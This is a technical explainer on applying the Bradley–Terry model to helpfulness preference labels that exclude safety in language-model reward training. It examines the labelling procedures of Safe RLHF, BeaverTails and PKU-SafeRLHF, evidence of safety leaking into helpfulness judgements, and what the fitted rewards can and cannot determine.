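# The Bradley–Terry model for helpfulness labels that ignore safety: assumptions and failure modes

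## The model, the labels and a running example

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score and treats the probability that a person picks one item over another as a function of the difference between their scores. Statisticians have used it to rank chess players, wines and scientific journals. Developers of language models use it to turn people's choices between two answers into a numerical reward, and then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward.

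Many developers ask raters which of two answers is more helpful, tell them to ignore safety, and record separately whether each answer is safe. The reward they fit to these choices should then measure helpfulness alone. Whether it does depends on the Bradley–Terry formula's assumptions and on a further assumption about how raters behave.

### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. At this stage it continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt, but often doesn't answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the three steps that became the standard way to turn such a model into an assistant. First, developers train it on example questions with good answers. Second, they show raters a prompt with two answers, ask which answer is better, and fit a reward model to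 the choices. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Third, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Because the reward only approximates what people want, developers also penalise the assistant for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β lets differences in reward move the assistant further. Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) explain in *Suan* that DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, since its loss comes from substituting the ideal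 trained model into that formula.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers also reward models for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. No program can check helpfulness in general, so developers still usually rely on comparisons to judge it.

### The formula

Write r(A) for the reward of answer A to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater chooses A over B with probability

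P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, known as the logistic function, converts any difference, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Reward difference | Odds of choosing the higher-scoring answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |

The probability flattens out as the difference grows: the first two units of reward add 38 percentage points and the next two add only 10. The odds keep growing at a steady rate, by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every unit. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds therefore gives back the reward difference exactly:

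ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B), where p = P(A over B).

Developers use this quantity, the log-odds, to work backwards from choices to rewards. If 88% of raters choose A over B, the model puts A's reward about 2 units above B's. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The choices therefore cannot determine the absolute level of either reward, and a reward of zero does not mean that an answer is bad or neutral.

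### Where the formula comes from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it took their names. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many separate arguments that lead to the same formula. One of the most influential came from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce's choice axiom holds that the relative odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever other options are on offer. If people choose in this way, each option has a positive number π, its strength, and a person picks an option from any set with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the set. For a set of two this gives

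P(A over B) = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)).

Setting r equal to the natural logarithm of π and dividing top and bottom by π(A) turns this into the logistic formula above.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived from noisy judgement. Suppose a rater perceives each answer's score with some random error and picks the one that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice, so a good fit is weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular.

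The formula entered the training of modern neural networks in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward to the choices and trained the software to maximise it. They asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than numerical scores in some domains. They likened the reward to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points also predicts who will win. Researchers applied the approach to language models from 2019 onwards.

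Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. In the original formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows, but people make some mistakes however large the gap is.

### The data record

When developers collect safety labels alongside helpfulness choices, each comparison yields a record with five parts:

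- the prompt, x;
- the answer that the rater called more helpful, y_w (w for "winner");
- the answer that the rater called less helpful, y_l (l for "loser");
- a safety label for the winner, s_w;
- a safety label for the loser, s_l.

Each answer has its own safety label, which is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. A pair can therefore contain two safe answers, two unsafe answers, or one of each. The helpfulness label is a single choice between the two answers. The record doesn't include the probability of that choice, which can only be estimated from many choices over the same pair or similar pairs.

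The arrangement goes back to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University. Workers first judged each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two questions independently. (The paper codes unsafe as +1 and safe as −1, which differs from the coding here only in notation.) *Safe RLHF* illustrates how the two judgements can conflict with a prompt asking how to become a serial killer. One answer complies in a complete and well-organised way and wins on helpfulness, while the other refuses, warns of the legal risks and wins on harmlessness. An unsafe-winner pair is one in which the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, so rewarding helpfulness conflicts with safety.

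Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later released a larger collection from the same university, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 items of preference data. Its labels also grade harm into three levels of severity, which the yes-or-no label does not record. Researchers still use the five-part record. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it in a September 2026 paper, where they also warn that users can prefer harmful answers.

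### Fitting helpfulness alone

Both Peking University papers fit a Bradley–Terry reward to the helpfulness choices and leave the safety labels out of that fit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, a paper on a method for training models directly on such records, state the reason. "Since preference labels reflect helpfulness rather than safety", they write, they apply the Bradley–Terry model to the helpfulness reward:

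P(y_w over y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Neither s_w nor s_l appears on the right-hand side. Nguyen and colleagues account for safety afterwards, by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any unsafe answer. Developers can therefore change the penalty without collecting new choices or changing r. However, everything later in the method relies on r measuring helpfulness. The formula for the ideal trained model uses the odds of the helpfulness choice directly, so a mistake about what those odds measure would carry over into the model's behaviour.

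### A running example

Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's locked wireless network. Three answers are available:

- Answer A gives working instructions. It is unsafe (s = 1), and its helpfulness reward is 3.
- Answer B explains lawful ways to get online, such as asking the neighbour for access or using a public network. It is safe (s = 0), and its reward is 1.
- Answer C is a bare refusal. It is safe (s = 0), and its reward is −1.

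The rewards are illustrative and represent the judgement of raters who follow the instruction to leave safety out. Response A does what the user asked, B meets the underlying need in another way, and C does neither. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other.

| Pair | Reward difference | Probability that the first answer wins | Safety labels (first, second) |
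|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 88% | 1, 0 |
| B against C | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 88% | 0, 0 |
| A against C | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 98% | 1, 0 |

If 100 raters compare A with B, about 88 of the records will be unsafe-winner records, which list A as the winner with safety labels 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The other 12 or so will list B as the winner, with labels 0 and 1. The comparison between B and C involves no safety conflict, and the reward is useful there because it scores a constructive answer higher than a flat refusal.

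### Two claims in one step

Applying the Bradley–Terry model to helpfulness alone combines two claims. They need different evidence, and either can be true while the other is false.

The claim of form is that each answer to a prompt has one number, its reward, and that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their rewards. This is a strong restriction. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities for n items, but only n − 1 free numbers in the model to reproduce them. For ten answers, that means 9 numbers for 45 probabilities. In the running example, the first two rows of the table fix the third. The odds of A over B are 7.4 to 1, as are the odds of B over C, so the odds of A over C must be their product, 54.6 to 1. The model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

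The model's substantive claim is that safety does not affect which of two answers raters choose, once helpfulness is accounted for. If raters found two answers equally helpful and only one were safe, they should split evenly between them. Helpfulness and safety may still be related. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the most helpful answer to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, and answer A fits that description.

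A small extension of the formula makes the difference visible. Let k stand for how much raters mark down an unsafe answer in spite of their instructions:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − k(s(A) − s(B))).

The claim of content is that k is zero. Suppose instead that k is 2. Raters now split evenly between A and B, choose A over C 88% of the time, and still choose B over C 88% of the time. The claim of form still holds, because a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C reproduces all three probabilities exactly. But A's score is now its helpfulness minus a penalty for being unsafe, and a developer could not detect this from how well the model fits. If the developer then subtracted a separate safety penalty, A would be penalised twice.

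Raters who ignore safety completely can still make choices that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. If such raters answer at random 10% of the time, as in the 2017 work, they choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 93% of the time. The odds for the first two pairs are each about 5.4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of about 29 to 1 for the third, but the actual odds are about 14 to 1.

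Choices among several answers to the same prompt can therefore show where the Bradley–Terry form fails. Testing whether the scores measure helpfulness apart from safety requires evidence from outside the fit, beginning with whether raters can follow an instruction to ignore safety.

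## Collecting helpfulness labels that leave safety out

Much of the public evidence on this point comes from Peking University. In *SafeDPO*, a paper on a variant of DPO that uses safety labels, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) described the university's PKU-SafeRLHF as the only open dataset with the labels they needed. Cherednichenko and Klypa were still using it in 2026 to train eight families of open models. How the university's raters understood "helpful" therefore affects much later work.

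### The two-stage procedure

Dai and colleagues took the labelling method for *Safe RLHF* from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023), a related project at the same university. Ji, Liu and colleagues gathered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers and had Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant, write several answers to each. About 70 raters then labelled the answers in two stages.

In the first stage, a rater labels a single answer safe or unsafe by checking it against the 14 categories of harm, which include violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The rater judges the answer together with its question, so an answer that defuses a dangerous question counts as safe. In the second stage, a rater sees one prompt with several answers, each already marked safe or unsafe, and ranks them twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Only the harmlessness ranking has to place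 every safe answer above every unsafe one.

Developers then break each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, which cannot be circular because they all come from one rater's ordering. Circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent, could arise only from combining different raters' rankings.

The BeaverTails team first had raters judge safety and rank the answers in a single stage. Raters and researchers disagreed about what makes an answer to a harmful prompt harmless, particularly whether a factual error counts as harm and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks. After they split the task, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, the share of labels that matched the researchers' judgement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

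For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues kept the two stages, expanded the list of harms to 19 categories and added OpenAI's GPT-4 to the labelling process. GPT-4 recommended safety labels and wrote an analysis of each answer, and the 28 raters used both to make their own judgements. When the raters then ranked the answers, they saw the safety labels and further comments from GPT-4. GPT-4 also checked the quality of 20% of the finished labels before any person inspected them.

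### What counts as helpful on a harmful request

Under the BeaverTails guidelines, raters ranking helpfulness should "exclude safety and correctness" and consider only whether an answer gives the questioner what they want. They should disregard law and morality, and "what is important is to get the job done!" If someone asks for a plan to commit a crime, the more detailed and workable plan counts as more helpful. Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for a way to make methamphetamine, where step-by-step instructions would be both helpful and extremely harmful.

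These instructions define what "helpful" means for a harmful request, which any such project has to do. It could mean doing what the user asked or serving the user's interests. In the running example, answer A, which gives working instructions for getting onto the neighbour's network, wins under the first meaning. Answer B, which suggests lawful ways to get online, could easily win under the second, since the user presumably wants a connection without risking a criminal record.

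If a rater chooses B, the record looks the same whichever meaning of "helpful" the rater had in mind. A rater who is thinking of the user's interests finds B more helpful, so the penalty k from the extended formula can be zero. If the rater is trying to judge only whether the answer did the job but cannot ignore its dangers, k is above zero. Collecting more choices under the same vague instruction will not separate these two cases.

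If helpfulness means doing what the user asked, the constructive answer B and the bare refusal C both fail, so raters have less reason to prefer B. The reward may then no longer distinguish the two, although developers usually want it to. If helpfulness means serving the user's interests, the reward already partly reflects safety, and a separate safety penalty will count part of it twice.

The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines are less clear on this. Ji and colleagues told raters to consider accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information, then how well the answer follows instructions. This reverses the BeaverTails rule on correctness, so helpfulness rewards from the two datasets measure different things. Ji and colleagues also described safety as independent of these three qualities, noting that an accurate answer on how to make a bomb would score perfectly on all three.

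Some of the guidelines' worked examples, however, favour the safer answer. One prompt asks how to capture a Florida panther. The first answer describes using tranquillisers, while the second explains the legal consequences of capturing an endangered animal and suggests supporting conservation. The guidelines treat the second answer as correct because it gets the panther's range and status right. In another example from the dataset, someone facing a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer suggests passing the money through an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and it is labelled both more helpful and more harmless. A rater could defend that choice as serving the user's interests, but not under the BeaverTails rule.

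### The case for separate labels

Dai and colleagues argue that asking raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately keeps the tension between the two from affecting their feedback. To test the benefit, they had raters relabel the answers from their first round of training with a single overall preference.

| Measure | Separate labels | One overall label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety | 61.65% |
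| Approval in quality checks | at least 90% | below 80% |

Both measures favour separate labels, but the 90% approval figure partly reflects the researchers' own cut-off, because they only accepted batches that reached that level. Separate labels raised agreement on helpfulness by about 7 percentage points. In the larger BeaverTails collection, where raters also ranked helpfulness separately, they agreed on it only 62.39% of the time, barely more than Dai and colleagues found for a single label. The projects used different prompts and answers, so these results do not contradict each other, but their figures for separate helpfulness labels differ by 6.6 points, almost as much as the gain from separating the labels.

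High agreement between raters also does not show that they left safety out. If a fraction p of raters prefer one answer, two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the running example, 88% of raters who ignore safety choose A over B, so two of them agree 79% of the time. If raters instead marked unsafe answers down by 6 units, against their instructions, B would win 98% of the time and agreement would rise to 96%. Raters who all broke the rule in the same way would therefore look more reliable than raters who followed it. Low agreement does not count against the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that raters will often disagree about answers of similar quality.

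For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues collected both kinds of label on the same answers and compared the models trained on each. They trained three generations of Alpaca, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the model it started from.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
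|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. However, the training algorithm changed along with the labels, so it could account for some or all of the gain. The models with one label were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, while the models with separate labels were trained with Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model and adjusts the weight on safety during training.

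The BeaverTails experiment has the same weakness, because it changed the labels and the algorithm together. With separate labels and Safe RLHF, the trained model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness in 85.57% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 82.57%. With a mixed label and a simpler algorithm, the figures were 65.07% and 68.64%. To isolate the effect of the labels, a developer would have to collect both kinds and train on each with the same algorithm. For example, a fixed weighted sum of the two separate scores could replace the single reward.

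These results give developers a reasonable practical reason to ask about helpfulness and safety separately, but they provide little evidence about whether safety still influences the answers to the helpfulness question.

### Signs that safety leaks into helpfulness

In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency for a judgement about one quality to influence judgements about others. A rater who finds an answer repugnant may sincerely think it is less clear or less useful too.

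In preliminary talks with the labelling team, Dai and colleagues learned that raters may struggle to understand "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote two guides. One covers the categories of harm, and the other explains the difference between ranking helpfulness and ranking harmlessness.

The layout of the task may also cause leakage. Raters in the BeaverTails project saw each answer's safety label while they ranked it for helpfulness. The preference guidelines first excluded safety from one of the two rankings, but then included an instruction to use the safety labels when sorting the answers, without limiting it to the harmlessness ranking. Some raters might rank an answer lower because it was marked "unsafe". Others, having read that a more workable crime plan is more helpful, might take the mark as a sign that the answer fulfilled the request and rank it higher.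 In the second case, k would be negative, and the reward would overstate how helpful unsafe answers are.

The most direct comparison is a small human study by Kim and colleagues. They took 100 questions from the test portion of a PKU-SafeRLHF release and had three models write two answers to each. One model was a supervised baseline trained only on example answers. The other two were trained further, one with Safe RLHF and the other with SafeDPO. Five raters who had passed a screening test judged the answers, with written instructions that excluded aspects of safety, such as morality, from helpfulness.

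| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

These raters found the baseline by far the most helpful, since it often complied with harmful prompts while the other two models refused. A reward model that Peking University had trained on its own raters' choices ranked the models in the opposite order. On a scale where the baseline scored 0 and a model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored 10, SafeDPO scored 4.86.

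Kim and colleagues trace the disagreement to the labels. In their example, a frustrated pet owner asks how to abuse the animal without anyone noticing. One answer explains how, and the other suggests ways to calm down. The dataset labels the second answer more helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the dataset often labels answers as more helpful when they are both helpful and safe.

They give only one example and no count, however, so their study cannot show how often this happens. They also told their raters to mark the answer that explains the abuse as helpful and harmful, and the answer that suggests calming down as unhelpful and harmless. They chose this rule because raters were more consistent when they counted the direct answer as helpful. The gap between 0.868 and 0.499 therefore partly reflects the rule and does not measure the size of the leak in the public data. The study does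 show that two reasonable definitions of helpfulness can reverse the order of the same models.

Kim and colleagues also point out that the pet owner's message contains two questions, one about frustration and one about abuse, and that an answer can help with either. The running example has the same structure, and so do many harmful prompts in which someone describes a real problem and proposes a bad solution.

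However, BeaverTails (Ji et al.) plotted the helpfulness rewards of safe and unsafe answers on test data and reported no significant correlation between reward and safety label. If raters had simply treated "safe" as "helpful", a clear correlation should have appeared.

That result doesn't rule out a smaller influence of safety on the helpfulness labels. If raters ignore safety, unsafe answers to harmful prompts should often get higher rewards, because they do what the user asked. Penalizing those answers for being unsafe would lower their rewards, and the two effects could cancel. The plot also pools answers to different prompts, although Bradley–Terry choices determine only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A better test would compare safe and unsafe answers within each prompt, after accounting for how fully each one follows the request.

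The reward model that scored SafeDPO at 4.86 provides a second piece of counter-evidence. It scored a model trained only on the harmlessness labels at 1.04 and the model trained on the helpfulness labels at 10. The reward model and the labels come from the same source, so these scores don't independently check what raters meant by "helpful", but they do rule out the possibility that raters gave much the same ranking for helpfulness and harmlessness.

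The evidence suggests partial leakage in the public data. Its size is unknown, and it is probably concentrated in prompts where a safe answer can meet some underlying need.

### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, and the halo effect is easier to see in these models' scores. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using three sets of instructions from different research groups. They suspect that GPT-4 marks harmful answers as unhelpful even when those answers respond directly to the question.

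In one of their examples, the user asks for the best scams for taking people's money. An answer that listed eight scams received helpfulness scores of 1, 2 and 1 out of 10 under the three sets of instructions. An answer that advised against scams and suggested legal ways to earn money received 8, 9 and 10. This example was chosen to illustrate their suspicion, but the overall results fit it too. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged a model more helpful than the supervised baseline.

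| Instructions to GPT-4 | Model trained on helpfulness labels | Model trained on harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' own | 37.77% | 65.12% |
| From *Safe RLHF* | 58.88% | 72.58% |
| From a third group | 46.62% | 65.88% |

Under all three, GPT-4 judged the model trained to be harmless more helpful than the model trained to be helpful. It favoured safety much more than the reward model trained on human choices, which ranked the two models in the opposite order by a wide margin.

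Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of nine aspects of a helpful answer, including accuracy, completeness and a polite, professional manner, but did not tell it to ignore safety. GPT-4 may therefore have applied its usual standard of helpfulness rather than failed to follow instructions. The wording of the instructions certainly affected the scores. When a user wrote of wanting to punch a colleague, an answer that rejected the idea and proposed a conversation instead scored 10 for helpfulness under one set of instructions and 1 under another.

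GPT-4's tendency to rate safe answers as more helpful affects how far the earlier comparisons can be trusted. GPT-4 was the judge in the BeaverTails experiment, where the model with separate labels won on helpfulness by a wide margin. That model was also safer, so GPT-4 may have rated it as more helpful partly because of its safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, raters saw GPT-4's comments as they ranked answers, and a batch could be sent back for relabelling after GPT-4 inspected it. If GPT-4 favoured safe answers there too, it could have shifted the human labels in the same direction.

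### Checks a developer can run

Instruction and training can change how raters work. In the BeaverTails project, raters' agreement with the researchers rose by more than 20 percentage points over two months of daily discussion, rejected batches and revised guidelines. But this agreement is evidence that raters leave safety out of their judgements only if the researchers also leave it out. Quality checks should therefore include comparisons whose correct label follows directly from the definition of helpfulness, such as a complete but dangerous answer against a polite refusal.

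A more informative check is to give the same pairs to different raters under altered instructions. A developer can assign raters at random to groups and change one thing at a time:

- whether the safety labels are visible;
- whether the instructions define "helpful" as doing what the user asked or as serving the user's interests;
- whether raters give a helpfulness ranking alone or a harmlessness ranking as well.

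Suppose 88 of 100 raters choose A, the unsafe answer, over B when the safety labels are hidden, and 73 of another 100 do so when the labels are visible. The log-odds fall from about 2 to about 1, so showing the labels lowers A's reward relative to B's by about one unit. With only 200 choices, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 1.75, but repeating the comparison over many pairs would narrow it. The check measures only the effect of what the developer changed. If raters in both groups dislike unsafe answers equally, their choices will match and the check won't reveal the leak. This is a reason to include a group with a sharply worded rule like the one in BeaverTails.

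The existing records also allow an easier check, which is to count how often the unsafe answer wins on helpfulness when paired with a safe one. Kim and colleagues mention that the public dataset contains many pairs where it does, which is further evidence that raters did not simply choose the safe answer. The share is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how well the unsafe answers did what the prompt asked. In the running example, raters who ignore safety prefer A to B 88% of the time, but if A were a clumsy set of instructions, the same raters could prefer B.

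A developer can learn more from the share by comparing it across groups of similar pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Among unsafe answers that carry out the request equally well, raters who leave safety out should choose those with severe harm as often as those with minor harm. If the share of unsafe winners falls as severity rises, raters are probably weighing the harm. The BeaverTails raters also recorded their certainty in each judgement from 0 to 3. If they were less certain about pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer than about equally close pairs of two safe answers, that would suggest they found the instruction hard to follow.

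## Fitting the reward and knowing what the fit determines

After collecting the labels, a developer uses maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The labels determine only some features of these rewards. Others depend on the network, how careful the raters were, and when the developer stopped training.

### From choices to a loss

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a single record is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which rewards are best. Reversing the sign and averaging then gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

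loss = average of −ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability would be a different objective. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A choice the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the summed loss, while one it gave a 50% probability adds 0.69.

The loss depends on d, the winner's reward minus the loser's. Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, the negative of the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Each training step therefore raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(d), so the choices the model gave the lowest probability move the rewards most.

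In the running example, suppose answers A and B both start with a reward of 0 and the step size is 1. If a rater chooses A, A's reward rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5, because σ(0) is 0.5. The gap is now 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the loss on this record has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. If the next rater also chooses A, each reward moves by only 0.27. If the next rater chooses B, each moves by 0.73 in the other direction.

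Suppose that 88 of 100 raters choose A over B. When A's reward is 2 higher than B's, each of the 88 wins for A pushes the rewards apart by 0.12, and each of the 12 wins for B pushes them together by 0.88. Both totals are about 10.6, so fitting leaves the gap at about 2, the log-odds of the observed choices.

### From a table of scores to a network

So far each answer has had its own entry in a table of scores. This works when every item takes part in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In assistant training data, an answer often appears in only one comparison, and the assistant will later write answers that no rater has seen.

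Developers therefore compute the reward from the text with a language model. Dai and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and replaced its last layer with a single-number output that had random starting values. The reward then has the form

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b,

where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer (a long list of numbers), and training adjusts w, b and the network that produces h.

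A single record now changes the reward of every answer with a similar representation. This lets the reward model score new answers, but it also gives some records more influence than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update depends on both the prediction error 1 − σ(d) and the distance between the two answers' representations. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, updates were still larger when the representations were farther apart.

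A refusal and a compliant answer are much farther apart than two programs that differ by one bug. On harmful prompts, a comparison such as A against C, the bare refusal, will therefore tend to change the network more than a comparison between two similar sets of instructions, even if the model is equally wrong about both. Xie and colleagues divided each pair's weight by this distance, which improved accuracy on reasoning comparisons by more than 5%.

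Developers usually judge the fit by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the winning answer also has the higher reward. In 2023 Dai and colleagues reported 78.13%, 75.73% and 77.32% for the helpfulness models from their three rounds of training, and 73.95% for one model covering all three rounds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone on 26 million pairs. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, but 70.6% on a collection of real human preferences. Much of the difference probably comes from how clear-cut the pairs are in each test.

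Disagreement between raters also limits how accurate any model can be. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed on helpfulness 69% of the time. If that rate holds for the test pairs, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater at most about 81% of the time, so 78% is close to the limit.

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher reward, so two reward models can be equally accurate and still output very different rewards.

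### A separate constant for every prompt

The raters' choices don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Because raters compare only answers to the same prompt, a developer could even add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the loss. In the wireless example, rewards of 3, 1 and −1 fit exactly as well as 103, 101 and 99. The term b in the network's formula also cancels in every difference, so the loss never moves it from its starting value.

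The labels therefore don't support statements such as "this answer to the wireless question is more helpful than that answer about baking bread". Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of each reward in their second and third rounds, which does select a constant. In a table of scores, the penalty centres each prompt's rewards on zero, so a prompt with three excellent answers would have the same average reward as a prompt with three useless ones.

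In practice the network's constants evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by pooling answers to many prompts and keeping the 30% with the highest rewards. People had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. With six open reward models, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's average reward from separately generated answers and subtracted it. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

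A network can learn that information from its earlier training or from patterns shared across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't keep it accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models on the ratings themselves, including each prompt's average. The larger model selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by a model of the same size trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

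### Comparisons that link safe and unsafe answers

The free constant between prompts is a special case of a more general result. Suppose each answer is a point in a graph, and a line joins two answers if a rater has compared them. Fang and colleagues note that the choices determine the scores, up to one overall constant, only if this graph is connected. If it splits into separate groups, a developer can shift all the scores in one group by the same amount without changing any predicted choice.

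For helpfulness labels that ignore safety, the important comparisons are those between safe and unsafe answers. If every recorded pair contained two safe answers or two unsafe ones, any fitted reward r could be replaced with r + t·s, where s is the safety label and t is any number, without changing the loss. This is because in each pair, either both answers gain t or neither does. The labels would then contain no direct evidence about whether raters find answer A, the working instructions, more helpful than answer B, the lawful alternatives.

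The network would still output a reward for A. If raters had preferred detailed and direct answers when comparing safe answers, A would probably score well for being detailed and direct. That might match what raters would choose, but there would be no label to check it against.

A developer could end up with such data by discarding every pair in which helpfulness and safety might conflict. Successful training can also reduce the number of links, because a safer model writes fewer unsafe answers for raters to compare. On the evaluation prompts of Dai and colleagues, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds. From the second round onwards, they also wrote new prompts to provoke the latest model into unsafe answers, which should have kept some links in the data.

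Raters can compare A with C indirectly by comparing A with B and B with C, because the two gaps add up to the gap between A and C. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in the estimated gap between two items by treating each comparison as an electrical resistor of one unit. The main term in the bound grows with the square root of the resistance between the items. A hundred direct comparisons of A and C act as a hundred parallel resistors, with a total resistance of 0.01. A hundred comparisons of A with B and a hundred of B with C give a resistance of 0.02, which makes the main term about 1.4 times larger.

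If only one comparison links the safe answers to the unsafe ones, the resistance between the groups is at least 1, however many comparisons there are within each group. The error in the estimated gap would then be at least ten times as large as with a hundred direct comparisons. These results apply to tables of scores. A neural network can also use evidence from similar prompts, but only if raters compared safe with unsafe answers on some of them.

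### Rater noise sets the unit

The size of a reward gap depends on the raters as well as the answers. In the derivation of the formula from noisy judgement, let u be an answer's true helpfulness and τ the typical size of a rater's error. As Sun and colleagues set out, the formula then becomes

P(A over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B))/τ).

The choices depend only on the ratio, so the fit returns r = u/τ. If the raters become twice as noisy, every gap halves.

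| Pair | Original raters | Gap | Raters twice as noisy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 88% choose A | 2 | 73% choose A | 1 |
| B against C | 88% choose B | 2 | 73% choose B | 1 |
| A against C | 98% choose A | 4 | 88% choose A | 2 |

A reward gap of 2 means that 88% of raters like these would choose the better answer. It doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in helpfulness, because the answers are equally helpful in both halves of the table.

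Sun and colleagues consider a related case where one language model writes both answers and their true scores follow a bell curve. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product of the raters' precision and the spread of the scores. When the square of that product is 1, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and when it is 10, about 84%. A developer who sees the share rise cannot tell from the choices alone whether the raters became more precise or the scores became more spread out.

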